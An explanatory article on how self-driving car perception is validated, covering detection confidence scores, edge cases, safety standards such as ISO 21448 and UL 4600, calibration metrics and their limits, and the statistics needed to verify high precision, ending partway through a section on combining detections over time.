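# Perception confidence and rare situations in self-driving cars: how validation works and what the evidence shows

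## What a self-driving car's perception reports and what validation must show

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and watches the road instead of a person. Engineers grade these cars on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, the software steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, nobody in the car has to do anything as long as the car stays within the conditions its developer approved. Level 5 has no such limit. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, such as those of the American company Waymo, are level 4.

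In a self-driving car's software, perception usually turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, planning works out a path among them, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Some developers now train one neural network to do most of this work, an approach called end-to-end learning. The same tasks still have to be done, but the boundaries between them are less clear.

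Perception always involves some guesswork. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the physical reasons: some radar pulses produce no return, every sensor has a limited range, objects can block one another from view, and all sensor data contains noise. The software therefore gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. Validation must show that a system acting on such uncertain reports is safe enough for the road.

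### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb at dusk, 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The camera records her as a detailed patch of coloured pixels but doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives accurate distances to a few dozen points on her coat. Radar does the same with radio waves. It shows her outline poorly, but it measures how fast she is approaching or receding, and it works better than the other two in rain and fog.

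A detector then processes this data, either sensor by sensor or merged. The detector is a neural network trained on many scenes in which people drew boxes around the objects. For the woman, it outputs a box (her position and size), a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score of 0.62. This score can be read as a 62% chance that someone is there only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 62% of detections with that score are correct. Developers have to test this separately.

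Next comes a threshold. If the developer has set it at 0.5, a box with a score of 0.62 stays on the list and a box with 0.45 drops off, and in a simple system the later stages then receive no trace of that second object. (Some trackers do accept low-scoring boxes as weak support for an object they already follow.)

The tracker links boxes from successive moments into one object with a speed and a heading. It may also store the probability that the object is real, called an existence probability, and update it with each new measurement. At ten measurements a second, the car travels 1.4 metres between measurements. A single miss does little harm, because the tracker estimates the woman's new position from her expected path, but the car travels 14 metres during ten misses in a row. Trackers also commonly wait for a few detections before they confirm a new object. This filters out brief false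 detections, but the car gets closer to the woman while the tracker waits.

The planner then receives a tracked pedestrian, predicts that she will cross the lane, and commands the brakes. At a firm but ordinary deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 24 metres to stop. That leaves 16 metres, the distance the car travels in eleven measurements, for everything that happens before the brakes take effect.

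### Counting correct and false detections

Testers measure how often a detector is right by comparing its boxes with reference labels, which are boxes that people have drawn on the same data. The usual measure is overlap, the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detected box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. Many tests require at least 0.5 for a pedestrian, so this detection passes. If the detected box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap falls to 0.33 and the detection counts as false. Since no other box matches the label, the pedestrian also counts as missed, which makes two errors for one person. A stricter overlap threshold, often 0.7 for cars, gives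 the same detector a lower score.

Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct. The detection rate, called recall in machine learning, is the share of real objects that the detector reports. The table gives invented but typical figures for a test set with 100 labelled pedestrians.

| Threshold | Correct detections | False detections | Missed objects | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
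| 0.3 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 81 | 9 | 19 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 68 | 2 | 32 | 97% | 68% |

The woman, who scored 0.62, is a correct detection in the first two rows and a missed object in the third. Suppose a life-sized figure on a bus-shelter poster scored 0.55. It would be a false detection at a threshold of 0.5 and would be discarded at 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 therefore handles both correctly, but it would fail if the next poster scored 0.8 or the next pedestrian 0.4. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector or more information.

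Which error is worse depends on the vehicle. A missed pedestrian can cause a collision, but so can a false detection, if the car brakes hard for nothing and the driver behind runs into it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that this second hazard is the worked example in ISO 21448, the main safety standard for this kind of error. An emergency braking system that backs up an attentive driver can use a high confidence threshold because the driver will see most of what the system discards, but a driverless car has no driver to do this.

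Public perception contests rely on these same counts. According to *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023), the organisers publish sensor data with labels for training, then rank entries by how closely they match labels that the organisers hold back. Such a ranking may treat a pedestrian 80 metres away on the pavement like one in the lane. This equal treatment starts in training. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), which draws on work at the supplier Bosch, notes that typical machine learning gives every example equal weight, whereas safety engineers multiply how often something happens by how much harm it does. A precision figure also means little without the conditions under which it was measured, so *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*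 (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the testing literature by scenarios and reference data as well as by metrics.

### Operating domains and edge cases

Each self-driving system has an operating domain, the conditions for which its developer specifies it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) includes place, time and weather among these conditions, along with the car's own speed and sensing range. A simple domain would be "dry roads in one city, below 65 km/h". A human driver can decide that the weather has become too bad to go on, but in a driverless car, as Koopman and Widen observe, the system itself must by default enforce the limits of its domain, and it must also cope when a sudden event puts the car outside them.

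Even a well-defined domain leaves gaps. Abrecht and colleagues argue that a domain can only be a coarse description, because nobody can list every property of the world that affects a camera image. The world also changes. When electric scooters appeared, many detection datasets contained no scooter riders, so a detector trained on them would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian, even though riders move at several times walking pace.

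Edge cases arise in such gaps, but the term has no settled meaning. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) collects several definitions. An older one from Koopman and co-workers stresses rare situations that need specific design attention. Another reserves "edge case" for an extreme value of one parameter and calls an unusual combination of normal values a "corner case". Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) instead defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is on the street. By this definition, winter parkas are an edge case for a car whose developer collected data only in summer.

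He illustrates the idea with a chart on which data from dry days forms one cluster and data from wet days another. A damp road after rain falls between them, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both clusters, so the software has no similar training data to extrapolate from. In both cases the developer needs more data, but can at least identify what kind.

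An event is harder to deal with if it belongs to the conditions the developer sampled but is too rare to have appeared in the sample. For example, dry pavement is sometimes slippery because of spilled oil or sand. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which will almost certainly not include the jackpot, the most important outcome. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. There may be so many different rare events that their combined risk is large even though the risk from each is negligible, a pattern called a heavy tail.

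The last kind of rare situation involves only objects that any decent training set contains, such as a person, a pole and a stop sign. When a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. If it is, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole up, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". School buses pose a similar problem, since the stop sign on their side applies only when it is swung out.

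Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake by a self-driving car, equipment defects aside, is by definition an edge case. This is useful in practice because it removes the excuse that a failure was "only" an edge case. As a factual claim it is doubtful, because a network can also misjudge an ordinary scene through sensor noise or its own limited capacity. Defining edge cases by under-representation works without Koopman's broader claim.

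### Two claims that need different evidence

A developer who wants the car to act on its list of objects has to support two claims. The first is that the reported objects are real. Labelled test data can be used to check this directly, for example by measuring how often a pedestrian is present when the software reports one with a confidence of 0.62. The second is that the training and test data cover conditions like the present one. Checking this requires comparing the data with conditions in the world, which vary more than the data do.

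The road worker shows that one claim can be true while another is false. The detector may correctly find the worker, the pole and the sign, all with high scores, which fully satisfies the first claim. But if hand-held signs were missing from training, the car may still stop, wait a moment and drive off into a closed lane. The poster at the bus shelter is the opposite case. The street is dry, the light is good and the data covers these conditions thousands of times over, but the detector reports an object that does not exist.

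An average detection rate hides failures in rare situations. If one labelled pedestrian in 100,000 appears in an unfamiliar setting and the detector misses every such person, the measured rate falls by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too little to show up in any test report. Confidence scores do not reveal these misses either, because the detector scores only the objects it reports.

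The dependence between the two claims runs mostly one way. Evidence that detected objects are real holds only as far as the conditions are familiar, because an error rate from sunny days supports only a statement about sunny days. Even in familiar conditions, a particular detected object may not be real. Unfamiliar conditions also do not always make the car behave wrongly. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a new type of road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops as it should.

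Their example also shows why correct perception and correct driving are different things. In the scheme they take from ISO 21448, a road condition triggers a weakness in a component, which then gives a wrong output that may or may not lead the vehicle to behave hazardously. The incidents that Koopman and Widen collect involve failures at different stages of this process. One robotaxi crashed into the rear half of a long articulated bus it was following. Its detector had found that half, but the tracking system ignored it in favour of the front half. In another incident, a robotaxi braked hard but struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. After stopping, it lost track of the person and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Better perception would have helped, but so would a rule against moving off before locating someone the car has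 just hit. Another driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph because its developer had programmed it to, which no test of perception could have revealed.

### What the standards require

The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software defect. A detector that mistakes a poster for a person has no such fault, because it works as its developer built it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers errors that occur without such a fault. The 2022 text, its first full edition, remains in force, though ISO registered the start of work on a revised draft in July 2026.

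ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know the scenario and whether it can lead to hazardous behaviour (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). The aim is to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. For known scenarios, developers test the sensing, the planning and the whole vehicle. For unknown ones, Betschinske and colleagues note, the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet testing, and it requires monitoring after release. A known scenario can still be an edge case. For example, a flooded underpass may be on the developers' list but almost absent from the training data.

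Developers must also set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will tolerate, and a validation target, a test result that supports the claim to have met it. ISO's examples are one accident per X kilometres, based on traffic statistics, and no hazardous behaviour during a test run of Y hours. X and Y are placeholders, and each developer has to justify the numbers. In the emergency-brake example, the criterion is that false braking should be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The benchmark is *B = M/A*, where *M* is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. Developers who want a cautious figure use the highest estimate of *M* and the lowest of *A*, which makes the required distance between events longer. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*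 (2026) describes a further step, splitting one overall criterion into separate targets for classes of scenario.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, instead centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The current third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It includes long lists of prompts to help people writing a safety case notice what they have left out. Koopman called these the "Did you think of that?" things, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, and they range from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*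 (2023), the text of the standard, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Whoever writes a safety case defines what counts as safe, which makes the approach flexible but is also its most obvious weakness.

The newest of the three is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a provisional ISO document published that December and also due for revision. It extends the two earlier ISO standards to machine learning and covers how developers specify and check datasets, choose metrics and thresholds, and keep re-evaluating a system in service. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) singles out completeness and independence among the dataset properties that matter for safety. Completeness affects whether situations are familiar to the system, and independence, for instance between training and test data, affects whether a measured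 error rate can be trusted. ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that the technology varies too widely and moves too fast for detailed requirements, and it asks for a project-specific argument instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 relies on somebody having already translated the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which it argues nobody has done for level 3 systems. A developer can therefore follow the document without knowing what rate of missed pedestrians is acceptable.

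### Where opinions divide

The standards don't settle what evidence is good enough, and there are five competing views. One is that confidence scores should be calibrated, so that detections scored 0.62 are correct 62% of the time. A second is that detections should agree between different sensors and over successive moments. A third is that cars should drive more miles on real roads. A fourth is that rare situations are too numerous for any fleet to encounter them all by driving. A fifth is that developers should search for such situations and simulate them. These views differ on three questions that evidence can address: whether confidence scores remain reliable in unfamiliar conditions, whether failures found on the road stay fixed, and whether crash rates fall as miles accumulate.

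## The case for calibration: turning confidence scores into probabilities

Training doesn't ensure that a raw confidence score matches how often the detector is correct. Supporters of calibration therefore use labelled data to adjust the scores. They group detections with similar scores, calculate the fraction of each group that is correct, and change the scores to match. A score of 0.62 for a woman at the kerb can then be read as a 62% probability that the detection is correct.

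### What a calibrated score makes possible

Developers can use a calibrated probability to calculate when the car should brake. Suppose a developer judges that hitting a person is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing. If *p* is the probability that somebody is there, braking does less expected harm when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds about 0.02. If the ratio were 4 instead of 50, the threshold would be 0.2. With uncalibrated scores, the developer has to find the threshold by trial and error, and do so again after every retraining, because a score of 0.62 from the new network may correspond to a different probability.

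Calibrated scores can also be used to estimate the number of false detections in unlabelled data. A detection with calibrated confidence *p* has a probability of 1 − *p* of being false, so adding up those values over a day's driving gives the expected total. Calibration also helps trackers that update the probability that an object exists, because they need a probability to start from. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) examines how calibration affects tracking. Calibration doesn't cover missed objects, because they have no score.

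The approach is cheap, too. The usual repairs need no new sensors or retraining, and anyone with fresh labelled data can check the result.

### Why raw scores come out too high

A detector's network computes an unbounded number, called a logit, for each possible object, and a fixed formula converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Training penalises the network, usually by the negative logarithm of the score it gave the right answer. The penalty is 0.105 for a score of 0.9, 0.010 for 0.99 and 0.001 for 0.999, but it never reaches zero. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can therefore still reduce the penalty by raising its scores, without being right more often.

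*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought this problem to wide attention. A 2005 study had found that neural networks of the time typically gave well-calibrated probabilities. Guo and colleagues compared a small network of an older design with a modern 110-layer network on small photographs sorted into 100 classes. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its calibration error was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one. Late in the modern network's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for the same images got worse, as measured by a logarithmic penalty.

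"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found more miscalibration in deeper and wider networks, in those trained with batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, and in those trained with less weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network. The paper doesn't claim to have proved what causes the miscalibration.

Post-processing can also introduce errors into a detector's confidence scores. The network proposes many overlapping boxes for one object, and post-processing removes the duplicates and the weak candidates. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, these steps turned scores that had been too low into scores that were too high. Developers therefore have to calibrate the final list of objects that the planner receives, because scores that are well calibrated inside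 the network may not be after post-processing.

### Measuring the gap

The standard measure of a classifier's calibration is the expected calibration error. Testers divide the range of confidence scores, from 0 to 1, into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

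Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, adapted this to detectors. A classifier has an accuracy because it gives an answer for every image. A detector gives no score to the objects it misses, so they used precision instead. The result is the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE:

D-ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*s* − *p*|

The sum runs over the bins. *N* is the total number of detections, *n* is the number in the bin, *s* is their average score and *p* is their precision. Here is an example with 1,000 detections in three bins.

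| Average score | Detections | Correct | Precision | Gap | Share of detections | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The contributions add up to 0.065, which most papers report as 6.5. The scores are too high in the first two bins and too low in the third. If the scores were accurate probabilities, we would expect 180 false detections, but there are 235, nearly a third more. Guo and colleagues suggest also reporting the largest gap, which is 0.10 here, when a single bad bin could be dangerous.

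### Including the position of the box

D-ECE counts a box that barely passes the overlap test the same as a perfect one, though the first may place a pedestrian half a metre from where she stands. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) therefore defines a localisation-aware version, LaECE. It replaces the gap |*s* − *p*| with |*s* − *p* × *o*|, where *o* is the average overlap of the correct boxes in the bin. If the correct boxes in the first row of the table overlap their labels by 0.8 on average, the target for that bin is 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.23. The paper computes the error separately for each class, in 25 bins, and then averages over the classes, so that cars, which are more common, do not outweigh cyclists.

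The ideal score still drops abruptly to 0 below the overlap threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that overlaps a real car by 0.48 counts as false, so its ideal score is 0, as if nothing were there. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) removed this drop by setting the threshold to zero. In their version, LaECE0, the ideal score is the overlap itself, 0.48 for that car.

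This gives the score more information but changes what it means. A score of 0.6 could mean that a pedestrian is certainly there but the box is inaccurate, or that the box is perfectly placed but the pedestrian has a 60% chance of being real, and the car should drive differently in each case. D-ECE more directly measures how well the score matches the probability that a reported object is real. A planner would do better with separate numbers for existence and position.

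### Repairing scores after training

The common repairs are called post-hoc calibration. They leave the trained network unchanged and learn a conversion from old scores to new ones on validation data, meaning labelled data that the developer kept out of training. There are three main methods.

Temperature scaling adjusts scores with a single number, the temperature *T*. The software converts a score to its logit, divides by *T*, and converts the result back into a score. For example, a score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Dividing by *T* = 1.39 gives 2.12, which corresponds to a score of 0.893. The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty on the validation data. A *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5 and a *T* below 1 moves every score away from it, so no single *T* can lower both a score of 0.95 and a score of 0.4.

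Platt scaling multiplies the logit by *a* and then adds a second number, *b*, which moves all scores up or down. In the example, the best values are *a* = 0.766 and *b* = −0.118.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher old score must never get a lower new one, and it needs no specific formula. It sorts the validation detections by score and calculates how often each group is correct. If the detections around 0.75 are correct 64% of the time and an equal number around 0.80 are correct only 60% of the time, it merges the two groups and gives both a new score of 0.62. It continues merging until the new scores rise in steps and never fall as the old scores increase.

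The table applies all three to the example, treating every detection in a bin as if it had the bin's average score.

| Old score | Precision | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.630 | 0.600 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.428 | 0.394 | 0.450 |
| D-ECE | | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0 |

Isotonic regression has zero error here because the error was measured on the same data used to fit the staircase. On new data some error returns, and with few detections it may be large. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) states that isotonic regression can be very effective with plenty of data but overfits small samples, where Platt scaling is safer because it has only two numbers to set.

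Simple recalibration methods can work well, but they can also do harm. Guo and colleagues reduced the calibration error of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling alone, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. On tabular data, however, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) found that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can make strong modern models worse. Similarly, when Oksuz and colleagues tested one detector on everyday photographs, a straight-line correction raised its LaECE from 15.7 to 16.8. The detector's scores had already been fairly good.

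### Calibrating during training instead

Other researchers change how the detector is trained, usually by adding a penalty for scores that don't match precision. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, 2023) proposes such a penalty and reports lower calibration error than strong baselines on six datasets, including the driving datasets Cityscapes and BDD100K. *Cal-DETR* (2023) builds calibration into a detection transformer, a more recent type of detector. This approach is attractive because training can change what the network computes, while a post-hoc method only adjusts its output.

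Kuzucu and colleagues, at the British self-driving company Five AI, argued that the comparisons behind these claims were unfair. Earlier papers had fitted the competing post-hoc methods on a different dataset from the one used for testing. When they did the same for a detector tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, isotonic regression slightly increased its D-ECE, from 12.8 for the raw scores to 14.2. Fitting isotonic regression on held-out COCO images instead reduced the error to 1.3.

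The baseline detectors had also been poorly trained. On Cityscapes, under the usual training recipe, the ordinary detector had a detection expected calibration error (D-ECE, where lower is better) of 13.8, compared with 8.4 for Cal-DETR. With longer training on larger images, the ordinary detector did better, at 2.9 to Cal-DETR's 4.0. The ranking also depended on the score threshold. Cal-DETR came first at the customary 0.30 but at none of the other thresholds tested.

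They then adapted the post-hoc methods to detection. For each class, they drop the lowest-scoring detections, which would otherwise dominate the fit, and fit a separate conversion to the remaining scores. They then choose a new threshold for the converted scores. They choose thresholds and measure accuracy using a combined error that counts false detections, missed objects and loosely placed boxes, from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst). All the methods in the table use the same basic detector design.

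| Method | D-ECE, everyday photographs | LaECE0, Cityscapes | Combined error, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 12.8 | 20.3 | 57.2 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 21.3 | 56.9 |
| Platt scaling | 0.9 | 9.6 | 57.2 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.3 | 9.0 | 56.8 |

The best training-time method on Cityscapes scored 16.8, much worse than both post-hoc methods. Kuzucu and colleagues also recalibrated 14 detectors of very different designs on the everyday photographs. The detectors' LaECE0 ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 before recalibration and from 6.7 to 8.9 after isotonic regression.

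However, Platt scaling tuned for D-ECE raised the localisation-aware error from 13.2 to 16.3, so a developer has to decide what the score should mean before calibrating it.

This evidence supports post-hoc calibration as the default for a car's detector, but training still matters. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts the result of Kuzucu and colleagues and concludes that calibration during training is worthwhile only where rescaling cannot fix the problem. Its example is tiny people in infrared images from drones. There, a shift of a few pixels destroys the overlap between predicted and true boxes, so the "correct" and "false" labels used in training are misleading. It considers overlap stable enough for cameras on vehicles. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) combines the two approaches by making the post-hoc step part of training, so that the network and its correction develop together.

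### Results on driving data in familiar conditions

Oksuz and colleagues made calibration one part of what they call self-aware detection. Their detector first averages the uncertainty (1 minus the score) of its three most confident detections and rejects the image if the average is too high. To set that limit without a supply of unusual images, they blanked out the labelled objects in ordinary validation images and used the results as examples to reject. For accepted images, the detector keeps only detections that score above a threshold chosen for each class and corrects their scores with a straight-line fit.

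Two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ATSS, were trained on street scenes from nuImages and tested on 45,000 images from BDD100K. After calibration, the localisation-aware error fell from 26.5 to 9.8 for Faster R-CNN and from 16.8 to 9.0 for ATSS, while the combined detection error stayed at 73.5 and 70.6. This test is somewhat harder than the one on Cityscapes because the test images came from a different collection than the training images, but the remaining errors are similar in both tests.

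Newer work has moved to the three-dimensional boxes that a planner uses. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends the detection benchmark of the nuScenes driving dataset to measure uncertainty about both an object's class and its box. It counts a detection as correct when its centre is close enough to the labelled centre, which suits planning better than overlap in an image. It also adopts the localisation-aware error and warns that the most frequent classes in nuScenes dominate simple averages.

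Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, found a case where temperature scaling, a simple correction unrelated to heat, only partly works. They studied the detection of people in infrared images, including a thermal driving dataset, and gave the detector the measured temperature difference between a person and the surroundings. Its calibration error was 0.142, but only about 0.05 when they mismatched the temperature readings with the images or discarded the readings' absolute scale. Temperature scaling removed most of the error due to scale but left the error due to correct matching. Their detector uses an unusual training method, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other detectors. Still, a developer who adds a sensor channel cannot assume that the old calibration still holds.

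All these figures depend on the labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) checked the annotations of several common datasets, including the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. After reviewers added missing labels to KITTI, some detectors scored higher, presumably because objects they had already found now counted as correct. A calibration test on the original labels would have wrongly treated those detections as false and lowered their scores.

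### How the choice of bins changes the result

Critics of calibration error point out that the same detector can get very different figures depending on how its scores are binned. If testers merge all three bins in the worked example, the average score is 0.82 and the precision is 0.765, so the error falls from 0.065 to 0.055. The scores haven't changed, but those in the third bin, which were too low, now offset some of those that were too high. Merging bins never raises the error.

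Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. With ten detections in a bin, even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 will show an average gap of about 0.07 by chance. Küppers and colleagues used 20 bins and Kuzucu and colleagues used 10 for the same measure, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the protocols match. *Beyond Classification* (2023) avoids bins by estimating a smooth curve.

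Testers can also lower D-ECE by adding worthless detections. Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel boxes that matched no object and had a score of 0. Each box was perfectly calibrated, so the average error fell. Adding 1,000 of them to the worked example would halve its D-ECE to 0.0325. Something similar happens by accident. One of their detectors reported 86 objects per image on photographs that contained 7 on average. Testers can avoid the problem by measuring only the detections that score above the threshold the car will use.

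These objections rule out comparing headline numbers, but they don't refute the case for calibration. Readers can check a developer's calibration claim if the developer fixes the threshold and the bins in advance and publishes the counts in each bin.

### What an average can hide

A more serious difficulty is that an average can hide poor calibration on rare classes and distant objects. Suppose 990 detections of cars are perfectly calibrated and 10 detections of cyclists score 0.9, but only 3 of those are real cyclists. The gap for cyclists is 0.6 but adds only 0.006 to the total. Averaging by class, as in LaECE, exposes the failure but doesn't provide the data needed to fix it. On a dataset with about a thousand classes, many of them rare, Kuzucu and colleagues could only reduce LaECE0 from 25.2 to 17.1 with a standard detector. The figure for their main detector was 7.7 on a dataset of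 everyday photographs with 80 classes.

Distance has a similar effect, because faraway objects have small boxes. Küppers and colleagues recalibrated SSD, a fast detector, by score alone and got a D-ECE of 1.3. But when they measured the error by box width and height as well as score, this recalibration had reduced it only from 11.4 to 10.7, so it had barely corrected the errors linked to size. Including the box dimensions in the recalibration lowered the error to 4.7. They also found larger errors near the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off a kerb often first appears.

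*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) treats size-dependent bias as a general flaw of detectors, and *Beyond Classification* reports two detectors with equal accuracy on medium-sized objects but different calibration. Developers can respond by calibrating separately by class, size and position, but each division leaves fewer detections per group, and the bins soon become too small again for reliable estimates.

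Individual scores may be poor even within a well-calibrated group. Kuzucu and colleagues measured how far each detection's score was from its own overlap. On Cityscapes, isotonic regression more than halved the binned error, from 20.3 to 9.0, but the average difference for individual detections fell only from 26.0 to 23.7. The binned error is the relevant measure for setting a fleet-wide rate of false detections, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the score for a particular pedestrian at a particular moment is reliable.

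### Calibrated but inaccurate

Since 765 of the 1,000 detections in the worked example are correct, a developer could give all of them a score of 0.765. The D-ECE would be zero, but the scores would be useless because they would no longer separate likely pedestrians from unlikely ones. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy as well as calibration.

The usual calibration methods cannot make a detector more accurate. Temperature and Platt scaling keep detections of the same class in their original order, and isotonic regression at most creates ties. If the figure on the bus-shelter poster scores 0.8 and the real woman 0.62, none of these methods will rank her above the poster. In the tests on driving data, calibration improved greatly but the combined error hardly changed. Kuzucu and colleagues tested detectors on everyday photographs, and the best-calibrated one still found only 77.3%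 of the objects at its chosen threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws the same distinction for fog, where recalibration can correct confidence while accuracy still falls.

A confidence score also covers only one reported box, while a planner needs an estimate of whether the road ahead is clear. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive that estimate from box scores. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for test regions of one fixed size, but the improvement disappeared for other sizes.

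Calibration is useful even when a detector is mediocre, because the developer can use calibrated scores to estimate how often its detections will be false, and can then slow the car down or add a sensor. If the scores are inflated, the developer will underestimate the errors and may not see the need for these precautions.

### How many detections it takes to verify 0.999

High scores matter most for everyday driving. If a car acts on 500 newly detected objects an hour, a true precision of 0.99 means five false detections an hour, while 0.999 means one every two hours. D-ECE barely reflects this difference because a gap of 0.009 counts no more in the top bin than it does around 0.5. With 20 bins, all scores from 0.95 to 1 also fall into a single bin, so high scores need a separate test.

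Suppose testers collect detections that scored 0.999 and find no false ones. If the true precision were 0.999, the chance of *n* correct detections in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995. So testers need about 3,000 detections without an error to claim, with 95% confidence, that precision is at least 0.999. If one detection is false, they need about 4,700.

Passing this test shows only that the score isn't too high, and a detector whose precision is exactly 0.999 will usually fail it. Measuring the false detection rate to within 20% either way takes about 100 errors, which at that precision means roughly 100,000 detections. Small validation sets can be especially misleading. If the top step of an isotonic staircase contains 200 detections and all are correct, the method assigns them a score of 1.0, though a false detection rate of 1.5% is still consistent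 with the data.

The detections also have to be independent. At ten measurements a second, a car that follows the same lorry for five minutes collects 3,000 detections, but these amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The developer should therefore count separate objects, and needs enough of them in each group the claim covers. Ten classes at three distances in four kinds of light and weather make 120 groups, which together require about 360,000 separate objects with scores near 0.999.

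Finally, the labels must be more accurate than the detector. If annotators miss one real object in 200, a detector with a true precision of 0.999 will appear to have a precision of about 0.994. Most of its apparent false detections will be real objects that the annotators missed, so someone has to re-examine each one by hand. All these requirements are modest for a score of 0.62, where a few hundred independent detections are enough to show whether the score is roughly right.

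## The case for agreement between sensors and over time

A car can combine several detections before it acts. The woman at the kerb scored 0.62 in one camera frame, but the camera takes another frame a tenth of a second later, and lidar and radar measure the same patch of road. On this view, an object has been shown to be real when several observations that could have failed separately all show it in the same place. If their errors are independent, a few mediocre observations can together provide the same certainty as a single score of 0.999, which takes thousands of independent detections to test.

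### Updating the probability that an object exists

A tracker that stores an existence probability updates it with Bayes' rule. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the object is real divided by the probability that it isn't. After each measurement, the tracker multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that measurement if the object is real divided by its probability if the object isn't.

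Suppose a detector reports a real pedestrian in 90% of frames and reports a pedestrian at an empty spot in 10%. Each detection multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is there by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The table starts from even odds.

| Detections in a row | Odds | Existence probability, independent errors | Existence probability, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
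| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 0.9986 | 0.90 |

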